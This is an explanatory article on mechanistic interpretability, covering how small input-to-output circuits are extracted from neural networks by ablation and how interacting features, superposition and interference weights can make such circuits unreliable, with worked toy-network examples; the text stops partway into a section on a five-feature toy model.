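# Extracting small input-to-output circuits from neural networks, and when interacting features make them unreliable

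## What a circuit from one feature to another is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which parts of a trained network do which parts of its computation. Some of its methods try to account for a whole network. Others look for the small part of the network that links one chosen property of the input to one output, and leave the rest unexplained. Researchers call that small part a circuit. Finding a circuit should take less work than explaining the whole network, but the parts left out may change what the circuit does.

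### Activations, weights and features

Each layer of a typical network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A unit called a neuron computes each new activation by multiplying each incoming activation by a weight, adding up the products, sometimes adding a constant, and passing the sum through a simple function. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change. In small test networks the function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Without the ReLU, two layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and each input would have the same effect on the output whatever the other inputs were.

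A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether a name has already occurred. The essay *Zoom In* proposed that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. In a layer of two neurons with activations 1 and 2, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

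Neurons often respond to more than one feature, although one neuron per feature would be more convenient, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gathers evidence of this, including a small language model whose neurons fired on about 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Some of this mixing is harmless. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, both at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but a change of coordinates separates them without loss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

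Superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, causes more trouble. A layer of two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others, and a reading along one feature's direction picks up part of another feature. This is called interference. Shi and colleagues work through three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, their readings are both 0.5. If all three are present equally, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. The arrangement works well as long as features are rare, because they then seldom occur together. Two independent features that each occur on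 1% of inputs are both present on one input in ten thousand.

### Three targets for an explanation

The word "circuit" has two common senses. In *Zoom In*, a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a coarser version, which connects components of the network such as neurons or attention heads (units that move information from one position in a text to another). The forum thread *What is a circuit?* opens with a question from a newcomer confused between these two senses. In both, a circuit is a part of a network that someone claims, subject to testing, is enough to carry out a stated piece of the network's computation.

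The narrowest kind of circuit is a single-feature circuit, which links one input feature to one output feature or output score. Few studies isolate exactly this. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) comes close with a toy network that splits into ten subnetworks, each of which corresponds strongly to one input feature. But the method found all ten by splitting the whole network at once.

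A circuit for a task, or for a chosen set of prompts, is larger than a circuit from one feature to another. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit involves many features and explains how they work together on sentences of this kind, but not what any one feature does elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, also start from a chosen set of inputs, the target data, which can be as small as two prompts or as broad as all code in the styling language CSS. They look for whatever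 parts of the weights matter on those inputs, without specifying a task.

A whole-network decomposition drops the restriction and splits all of a network's computation into parts, using data from the full range of inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into parts that must add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of these parts as possible.

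### Cutting out a path, with numbers

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network and seeing what changes. A small network with three inputs, which serve as the features, illustrates this. Each input is either 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally common.

```
h1 = ReLU(2·x1)            y1 = h1 + h2 + h3
h2 = ReLU(x1)              y2 = 3·h4 − h2
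h3 = ReLU(x2 + x3)
h4 = ReLU(x2 − x3)
```

The proposed circuit from input 1 to output 1 runs through h1 and h2. It uses four of the eleven nonzero weights, two in each layer. Neuron h3 also feeds output 1, so anyone running the circuit alone has to substitute something for h3.

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's value with 0. This is easy, but h3 may rarely be 0, and later parts of a network may rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, perhaps for this reason. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues' set kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved grammar but removed the information that identifies the answer. Resampling uses the neuron's actual value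 on another input. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, substitutes such a value only along chosen connections and leaves the neuron's other effects unchanged.

We now set x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and switch input 1 from 0 to 1. The average of h3 over all eight inputs is 1. For resampling, the table uses h3 = 2, taken from an input with x2 = x3 = 1.

| What replaces h3 | y1 when x1 = 0 | y1 when x1 = 1 | Rise |
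|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full network) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Resampled value | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The rise is 3 every time, and it stays 3 for the other settings of x2 and x3. As an account of what input 1 does to output 1, the circuit is exactly right. The levels disagree, however, so a study that scored the raw output would mark the circuit down under zero ablation, while one that scored the rise would not. (The mean row matches the full network only because h3 happens to equal its average here. With x2 = x3 = 1 it would be off by 1.)

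The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest. With h1 and h2 set to zero, input 1 has no effect on output 1, as expected. But output 2 also changes, from 2 to 3 on the input (1, 1, 0), because h2 feeds both outputs. Cutting only the connections from h1 and h2 to output 1 avoids this side effect, which is one reason to describe a circuit by its connections and not just its neurons.

The extraction works because of this network's particular weights. Neuron h3 mixes inputs 2 and 3, but it is not on the path and only adds a term to output 1. If h1 also received input 2, the effect of input 1 could depend on input 2, which is a feature interaction.

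### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. M is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and F is a score of how well either performs the task. In the small network, F can be the rise in output 1. For GPT-2, it was the average difference between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit reproduces what the full network does. The measure is the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, where M is the full network and C is the circuit. A smaller gap is better. The small network's gap is 0. GPT-2 scored 3.56 and the 26-head circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

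Such a number means little without the ablation and the inputs used to compute it. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the intact model scored 1.14 on one kind of prompt, while a circuit of 189 attention heads scored 1.26 under resampling and 1.62 under mean ablation. The formula above counts the circuit's higher score as a failure of faithfulness, and the gap is four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling. The score also depends on the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a GPT-2 circuit for the same name-completion task, found on prompts with two people. Its faithfulness score was 0.07 on those prompts, −0.41 on a variant with filler, and −0.62 on prompts with three people.

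**Completeness** means that the circuit includes every part that contributes. If a network has two identical pathways and either one is enough to give the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of parts K from both the circuit C and the full network M, and measure |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|. If K is the pathway in the circuit, the difference is large, because the full network can still use the other pathway. For a complete circuit, the difference is small for every K. In the small network, the difference is 0 for every K: the circuit and the full network each score 1 without h1, 2 without h2, and 0 with both neurons removed.

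All but the smallest circuits have too many subsets to test every one. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found small differences when they tested random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, but when they searched greedily for bad cases, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but even random subsets showed that it was incomplete. Good faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

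**Minimality** requires every part of the circuit to contribute. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v after removing K makes a real difference. Removing K first accounts for redundancy, since when two pathways are identical, neither looks necessary until the other is gone. The small network needs no such K, because removing h1 alone causes a drop of 2 and removing h2 alone causes a drop of 1. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed this test, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

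Work on splitting weights uses two of these words differently. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), "faithfulness" means that the parts add up to the original weights, and "minimality" means that each input uses as few parts as possible. Even when the parts add up exactly, a circuit drawn from them can reproduce the network badly.

### Choosing the unit

Whole neurons and attention heads are the obvious units for a circuit, but if each carries several features, the circuit will include features irrelevant to the question. Three other units are meant to avoid this problem.

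A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. Its training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many directions. Researchers often call these directions "latents" rather than "features", because a direction may not match any feature the original network uses.

A transcoder is an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore stands in for the layer's computation, while a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. A circuit built from either is a circuit of a substitute for the original network, so it is only as good as the substitute's approximation.

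A rank-1 subcomponent is a piece of the original weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives its formula as a matrix $uv^{\top}$, where the direction $v$ determines what the piece reads from its input and $u$ determines where it writes the result. The first layer of the small network contains a piece with v = (1, 0, 0) and u = (2, 1, 0, 0), which reads input 1 and writes twice its value to h1 and once its value to h2. The whole circuit consists of this piece and a second one, with v = (1, 1, 0, 0) and u = (1, 0), which reads h1 + h2 and writes to output 1.

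### What there is to save

Explaining a whole network takes a lot of data and computation. Shi and colleagues report that two published protocols used 500 million tokens (word fragments) of text to train a single sparse autoencoder at one site of a model with about two billion parameters. One open collection of over 400 sparse autoencoders used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. A partial extraction might need fewer examples (inputs that a researcher has to collect and run), less computation for the search, or less memory to hold the candidate parts during the search.

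A method can achieve some of these savings without the others. In a toy network with 100 input features, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked only for the parts that handle three of them. The search needed as few as 5 candidate parts per weight matrix, compared with at least 100 for the whole-network version, and converged in about 500 steps instead of about 2,500. This saved memory and computation. Fewer steps also meant fewer draws of data, but every step still used a batch of general inputs as large as the batch of target inputs, and the study did not test how few distinct examples would be enough.

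The small network shows why the general inputs are needed. If a researcher had only examples with x2 = x3 = 0, h1 = ReLU(2·x1) and h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − 5·x2) would behave identically, and no amount of computation could tell them apart. With the first formula the circuit holds on every input, but with the second, switching on input 2 sets h1 to zero and cuts the effect of input 1 from 3 to 1. Two questions therefore apply to any partial extraction: how much it saves in examples, computation and memory, and when other features make the circuit it finds unreliable.

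## Why interacting features make a circuit depend on context

In the small network with h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − 5·x2), a circuit extracted with input 2 off overstates the effect of input 1 when input 2 is on. How badly such a circuit can fail depends on how much one feature changes the effect of another, which can be calculated with a simple formula.

### Measuring an interaction

Call the two features A and B, and write f(a, b) for the output when A has the value a, B has the value b and everything else stays fixed. With B off, switching on A changes the output by f(1,0) − f(0,0). With B on, it changes the output by f(1,1) − f(0,1). Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the pairwise interaction:

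```
I(A, B) = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)
```

With x3 = 0, the network above outputs 2 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −2. The original network, with h1 = ReLU(2·x1), outputs 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0. The table shows the formula applied to four simple functions of two features. XOR is on when exactly one of its inputs is on.

| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Effect of A, B off | Effect of A, B on | Interaction |
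|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The neuron ReLU(A + B − 1) computes AND when A and B are each 0 or 1. If a researcher looks for the circuit from A while B is 0, the neuron outputs 0 whatever A is, and the search finds nothing. If B is 1, the neuron outputs A, so A alone seems to control the output. With OR, A has its full effect when B is 0 and none when B is 1. In both cases, a circuit found at one value of B correctly describes A's effect at that value but not in general.

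The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose A and B each add 2 to a model's log-odds for some word, starting from −4. (The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the word's probability.) The log-odds are −4 with neither feature, −2 with either one alone, and 0 with both, so the interaction is zero. The matching probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of 0.28. A circuit can therefore depend on context when the output is measured as a probability, even if it doesn't when the output is measured in log-odds.

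Averaging a unit's contribution over contexts hides how much it depends on context. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages a unit's contribution over every order of adding the units. In a two-input AND, A contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In an OR, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so its value is also 1/2.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) measures a unit's importance given the units already present, and takes the minimum across these contexts instead of the average. The paper is mainly about variable selection in statistics, but it extends the method to sparse autoencoder latents and circuits. It assumes that a unit with zero importance in one context still has zero importance when more units are added. Under that assumption, a minimum of zero means that the unit is redundant once all the others are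 present. OR satisfies the assumption, and each of its inputs is redundant given the other. AND violates it, because A has no importance alone but full importance once B is present. The minimum would therefore mark both inputs of an AND as redundant, although removing either one switches the output off.

### Removing parts and adding them back

Most circuit searches compare two runs of a model. The clean run uses an input on which the model does the task, and the corrupted run uses that input with a small change that alters the answer, such as a different name. Noising swaps activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and denoising swaps clean activations into the corrupted run. In both cases, a part belongs to the circuit if swapping its activations changes the output.

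If two parts feed an AND, noising finds both, since losing either one turns the AND off. Denoising finds neither, since it tests each part while the other is still corrupted. For an OR, noising finds neither and denoising finds both. These results follow from the table above, because noising measures A's effect with B on and denoising measures it with B off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives them for gates that feed the output directly. It adds a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately. Both procedures recover an ADDER in full.

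When a search cannot fully detect a gate, the algorithm determines which of the gate's inputs it keeps. Suppose a greedy search uses noising on an OR gate with inputs A and B. It corrupts A first, and the output doesn't change, so it leaves A corrupted. When it then corrupts B, the output changes, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Methods that estimate every effect at once from gradients keep neither input.

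Chen and colleagues also work out the smallest circuit that would pass each kind of test. A faithful circuit needs every edge into the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge into each OR gate. They test completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the full network and checking that the task fails. To pass, the circuit needs every edge into the OR and ADDER gates, but only one into each AND gate, because cutting one input is enough to disable an AND gate. A method that rewards both faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to leave out alternative inputs to OR gates.

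On GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran both procedures and classified edges as AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. The two circuits have to contain about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges end up in the wrong class. On the name-completion task, removing two inputs of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input of an OR gate did little damage, and removing two inputs of an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. These results partly follow from the sorting, which already relied on how much single edges mattered. Stronger evidence is that the inputs of OR gates came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND gates typically combined components with different functions.

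Combining the two procedures made the extracted circuits more repeatable. In a test of one search method with 1,000-edge circuits, those from noising alone differed between random starts by about 90 more edges than those from the combined procedure. But faithfulness stayed about the same, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical.

The sorting would also misclassify an XOR as an ADDER, because either input changes the output under both procedures, even though the interaction in an XOR is larger than in an AND or an OR. The edges in these experiments connect attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons in a language model), each of which can carry many features. The gates therefore describe interactions between components rather than between individual features.

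### Causes that stand in for each other or cancel

Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the trouble with OR gates is an instance of an older problem in the philosophy of causation. Ablation tests use a counterfactual definition of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw caused the break. This is called overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each be enough to push a third to the flat top of its response curve. Removing one of them then barely changes the third, so a search that removes one neuron at a time would discard both.

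In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. GPT-2's backup heads act like Billy's rock. Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove a part already known to matter and see what takes over. With overdetermination, removing a single part doesn't show the researcher where to look. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

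It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 are not conclusive evidence of it, since backup heads would also show up as OR edges. Mueller recommends using more varied data and testing each part both by ablating it when it is active and by injecting its activation when it is not. Injection finds a part that is sufficient for the effect even if other parts make it unnecessary.

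Mueller also argues that B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), who ducks (B) and survives (C). The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The same thing happens if B = A and C = 1 − ReLU(A − B), where A is the boulder. When A is on, forcing B to 0 lowers C from 1 to 0. But switching A on and letting B follow leaves C at 1. B affects C only when A is on, so A and B interact. A chain can also fail without an interaction. If B = A and C = B − A, then A affects B and B affects C, but A has no net effect on C because its two paths to C always cancel.

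This matters to anyone who builds a circuit from separately tested links. Mueller gives conditions, due to Halpern, under which a chain does hold. For example, it holds if A can bring about every value of B and every causal path from A to C runs through B. Single neurons or features seldom meet both conditions, because many units feed each one and many paths bypass it. The full set of activations passed from one layer to the next would meet the second condition, but it is too large to interpret as one unit.

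Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example of cancellation in a trained network. In a one-layer language model, one transcoder feature responds to new lines in computer code. Text position has little net effect on this feature because it acts through two paths that nearly cancel. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from position, but position also reaches it through attention, with nearly the opposite effect. A line fitted to the two contributions has a slope of −0.993, and their sum is a roughly constant bias. A circuit that included only the direct path would therefore show a large effect of position that almost vanishes in the full model.

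A search can also miss links that matter only locally. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a small language model, had extracted a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no incoming connections, because the search kept only parts that changed the final prediction. Mueller reran the search with that single feature's activation as the output, while still allowing many input features. It found features for particular numbers, which led to features for number sequences and then to features for increasing sequences. It also returned irrelevant features, including some for numbers inside citations, which were common in the examples.

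### Interference from overlapping directions

Some interactions are necessary for the task. A network that judges the sentiment of film reviews has to treat "not good" differently from the sum of "not" and "good". Interference, by contrast, is unwanted, and it isn't always an interaction.

Take again the three features with directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose that the network should simply copy each feature to its own output. Reading the features back along their own directions gives

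```
output 1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3)
```

and similarly for the other two outputs. The ideal weights from features 2 and 3 to output 1 are zero, so both weights of −0.5 are interference. Without the ReLU, switching on feature 2 always lowers output 1 by 0.5. This is an error, but the same error in every context, so the interaction between features 1 and 2 is zero. With the ReLU, feature 2 has no effect on output 1 when it occurs alone, but it still lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 when feature 1 is on. The interaction is now 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. The ReLU has removed the error from inputs with one active feature and left an interaction on inputs with two.

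If the overlap is positive, the ReLU needs a negative bias to remove the interference. Suppose two directions are 60 degrees apart, so that each feature adds 0.5 to the other's reading. Subtracting 0.5 before the ReLU removes this false signal, but also shrinks a real feature of strength 1 to 0.5. When both features are on, each output is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the interaction is +0.5. Shi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general terms, with a nonlinear readout suppressing small, rare interference but also shrinking the real values. In their extreme case of two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variation in both as the features become rarer, while any linear readout loses at least half of it. One way to achieve this recovery is to give the features opposite directions, but they then cancel completely when they occur together at equal strength.

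Correct features do not guarantee correct connections in a circuit. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if the features in two layers are in superposition, so are the weights between them. Expanding those weights into feature-to-feature connections produces many connections that serve no purpose, which the paper calls interference weights. It defines them in two ways. One compares the observed weight with the ideal weight, which a network with room for every feature would have. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss, the network's average prediction error.

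Olah and colleagues' first toy network represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A harder version represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to compute a more complicated function. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a cutoff on size could not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

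The 2026 study of a one-layer language model found interference in a network trained on real text. Its training data include "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete after the fragment "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about as close as a language model comes to a circuit with one input feature and one output score, and reading it alone would be misleading. It does little harm in the full model because other paths usually lower the score of "utions" when "IN" occurs. The weight's measured effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

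A large weight can also reflect a real connection. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. Removing interference did not leave a simple network, however. Transformer Circuits Thread expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But in a random sample of connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, so tens of millions of them would still need an explanation.

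Measuring how the loss changes without each weight takes much less computation for a narrow circuit than for a whole network, where it is impractical. With 10 million features on each side of a layer, there are 100 trillion pairs. Choosing one input feature leaves 10 million connections, and also choosing one output feature leaves a single direct connection. Olah and colleagues suggest applying the computationally demanding definitions to small sets of weights in real models, to check methods that need less computation.

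### How many interactions to expect

With n features there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and each could have an interaction of its own. If most of those interactions were large, no small set of tests could establish when a circuit holds. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which most of them are close to zero. They extend the pairwise formula to any set S of inputs:

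$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,[v(T)-v(\varnothing)]$$

Here v(T) is the output when the inputs in T keep their values and a baseline value replaces every other input. For two inputs, the definition reduces to the formula above. The network's output on any masked version of the example equals the baseline output plus the sum of the interactions of all subsets of the unmasked inputs.

The proof needs three conditions. First, interactions among more than some number M of inputs must be zero. Second, the average output must not fall as more inputs become visible. Third, when the number of visible inputs drops from m to m′, the average output must stay at least (m′/m)ᵖ times its former value, for some constant p. These conditions put an upper bound on the number of sizeable interactions, usually far below the number of possible ones. The bound becomes weak if positive and negative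 interactions nearly cancel, because many large interactions can then add up to a small total.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as the inputs. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible subsets of these words, an average of about 29 to 51 had an interaction above 5% of the strongest one.

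That is few compared with 1,024, but still a lot for someone who wants to treat one word in isolation. At most ten of the 29 can be effects of single words, so even in the sparsest model, the average sentence had at least about 19 interactions among two or more words, and the average word took part in nearly four of them.

In some cases, interactions are not sparse at all. Random noise is one example. An interaction among five inputs adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs accumulate. Other examples are periodic functions and parity tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, where changing any one input reverses the answer. Ren and colleagues also list a large OR, such as "at least one of these image patches is blue". With ten patches, the formula turns this one rule into 1,023 interactions, each equal to +1 or −1.

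The number of terms needed in the last case depends partly on which kinds are allowed. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, allow OR terms alongside AND terms, so the ten patches need only one term. They require the average output to rise smoothly as more inputs become visible. Across image, text and 3D-shape models, they found averages of between 10.2 and 79.1 sizeable terms per example, out of 2,048 possible terms in the image and language models. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the outputs on masked inputs almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.997.

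These results relate words or image regions to the final output of a whole network, one example at a time. They do not locate a circuit or count interactions between internal features. Some of the interactions do recur across examples. A list of 100 common interactions covered 83% of the sizeable ones in a test on faces with glasses, and 69% in a test on 3D models of motorbikes. If internal features behave similarly, a circuit from one feature might need only a modest list of exceptions, but writing that list would require knowing which other features to test.

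### The argument that unrelated circuits do not interact

The way some methods define a part gives a more direct reason for optimism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trains its weight components so that, on any given input, one can remove the unneeded ones in any combination without changing the output much. Training includes a search for the combinations whose removal would change the output most. Suppose component c is needed on some input and c′ is not. If training succeeds, the output is about the same with c′ present, absent or partly removed, so c can function regardless of c′. Many of the components look highly specialised, and two components that serve very different contexts should rarely both be needed on the same input, so most pairs presumably do not interact much.

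The guarantee does not cover inputs that need both components, and on those inputs the training requirement does not prevent c and c′ from forming an AND. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* predicts interactions in two cases. Components that work together, such as those for closing brackets, could interact strongly within their group, although a small group is easier to study than the whole network. A few components are active on nearly every input and probably interact with almost everything. The paper argues that these would still be manageable if there were reasonably few of them.

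A preliminary measurement on a four-layer language model partly fits this picture. The score for each pair of components in the first matrix of an MLP layer is the product of how much they write to the same neurons and how often they are strongly active on the same token. A component compared with itself scores 1. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1, and many of the high scores were within groups of related components or involved a few components that interacted with many others. The second layer had many more high scores, possibly because the decomposition of that layer was faulty.

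The paper calls the score crude, and the score does not measure whether an interaction changes the model's output. It is also low when two components are rarely active together. If c′ is active on 1% of the tokens where c is active, at the same strength, the score is about 0.01 even when the two write to exactly the same neurons. A low score can therefore mean that two components never affect each other, or that they affect each other strongly on the few tokens where both are active.

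### Rare features seldom occur together

The same difficulty affects any extraction from a sample of ordinary inputs. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, the expected counts are:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 9,801 | 99 |
| A on | 99 | 1 |

About 100 examples of each feature may be enough to estimate its usual effect. But there is a 37% chance that the two features never occur together in the sample, in which case it contains no information about f(1,1) and the interaction could have any value. It takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of at least one joint example, and a million to expect 100.

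A single input with both A and B active gives almost no information about their interaction, because every other active feature also changes the output. If the variation from those other features is about the same size on all inputs, the error in the estimated interaction is ten times the error in the estimated effect of A with B off. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes 100 times as many inputs.

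The average effect of A reveals little about how much that effect depends on B. If the output is A AND B, switching A on or off changes the output only on the 1% of inputs where B is on, so the average effect is 0.01 and a search would probably discard A. If the output is A OR B, the average effect is 0.99 and A looks almost entirely independent of context. Either way, the resulting circuit is right on about 99% of ordinary inputs and wrong when B is on, an error that would barely lower an average faithfulness score.

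Selecting inputs that contain A reduces the compute needed for the search but does not solve this problem. With 100 such inputs instead of 10,000, A's usual effect is still easy to estimate, but B is still present in only about one of them. If there are 1,000 other features, each active on 1% of inputs, a typical input contains ten of them, and about 630 appear at least once in the 100 inputs. If A's effect varies widely across the sample, something is interacting with it, but a single appearance is seldom enough to show which feature is responsible. Real features are also not independent, since some pairs occur together constantly and others almost never do.

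Researchers can test rare pairs without waiting for them to occur by writing inputs that contain both features, or by setting the activations directly. For one feature A and 1,000 possible partners, this takes 2,002 runs in each context: two with every partner off, and two for each partner. Testing every pair among the 1,001 features would mean testing 500,500 pairs instead of 1,000. But even the smaller test requires a list of possible partners, which a search restricted to A does not provide. It also puts the network in states that were rare in training. A sample can miss a pair that occurs on one input in 10,000, and because the pair is so rare, it also contributes very little to the training loss, so interference between the two features can remain after training.

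## Tests on toy networks whose mechanisms are known

Nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary trained network, so a wrong extraction can go unnoticed. Researchers therefore try new methods on toy networks first. These networks have so few weights and such simple tasks that researchers can work out most of the right answer in advance. Even so, one standard test network turned out to compute something other than what its designers had hoped. Most of the tests concern parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts.

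### What the parts should be like

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims for splitting a network's weights into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, only a few should be used on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

Each aim rules out something the other two allow. If inputs could need any number of parts, each weight could be its own part. If parts could be complicated, the whole network could count as one part. If the parts did not have to add up, they could reproduce the network's outputs through a different computation.

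A simple part of a network can still involve many neurons. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, the relevant weights might belong to neurons in several layers, and those neurons might also do other things. Braun and colleagues expect that removing this part would change the output only on inputs for which the network uses the fact.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, each of which is a full set of weights for the network. For each training input, it runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then adds up the parts with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. One further penalty pulls the sum of all the parts towards the original weights, and another makes the active parts simpler.

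*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by some of the same researchers, describes three problems with this method. Storing 100 parts takes as much memory as storing 100 copies of the network. The researcher has to choose in advance how many parts an input needs, and the results depend heavily on that number. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a part, which can be very different from the effect of removing it.

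The stochastic version splits each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents instead. A matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns has 50,000 entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 1,050 numbers: 1,000 for the direction it reads and 50 for the direction it writes. The stochastic version also replaces gradients with actual ablations. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1:

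```
m = g + (1 − g)·r,   with r drawn at random between 0 and 1
```

A subcomponent with importance g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. Training adjusts the subcomponents so that the output stays about the same whatever amounts are randomly removed within these limits, while a penalty pushes every importance towards 0. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only on inputs where removing it would noticeably change the output.

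Removing a random amount of each component catches errors that complete removal would miss. For example, a weight of 1 could be written as 1 + 5 − 5. The 5 and −5 correspond to nothing in the network, but removing both completely leaves the weight at 1, so they would pass a test that always removed them completely. Removing 40% of the 5 and 70% of the −5 changes the weight to 2.5, which reveals the error.

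### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test network comes from Elhage and colleagues. It squeezes five input features into two hidden activations and then tries to restore them:

```
output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

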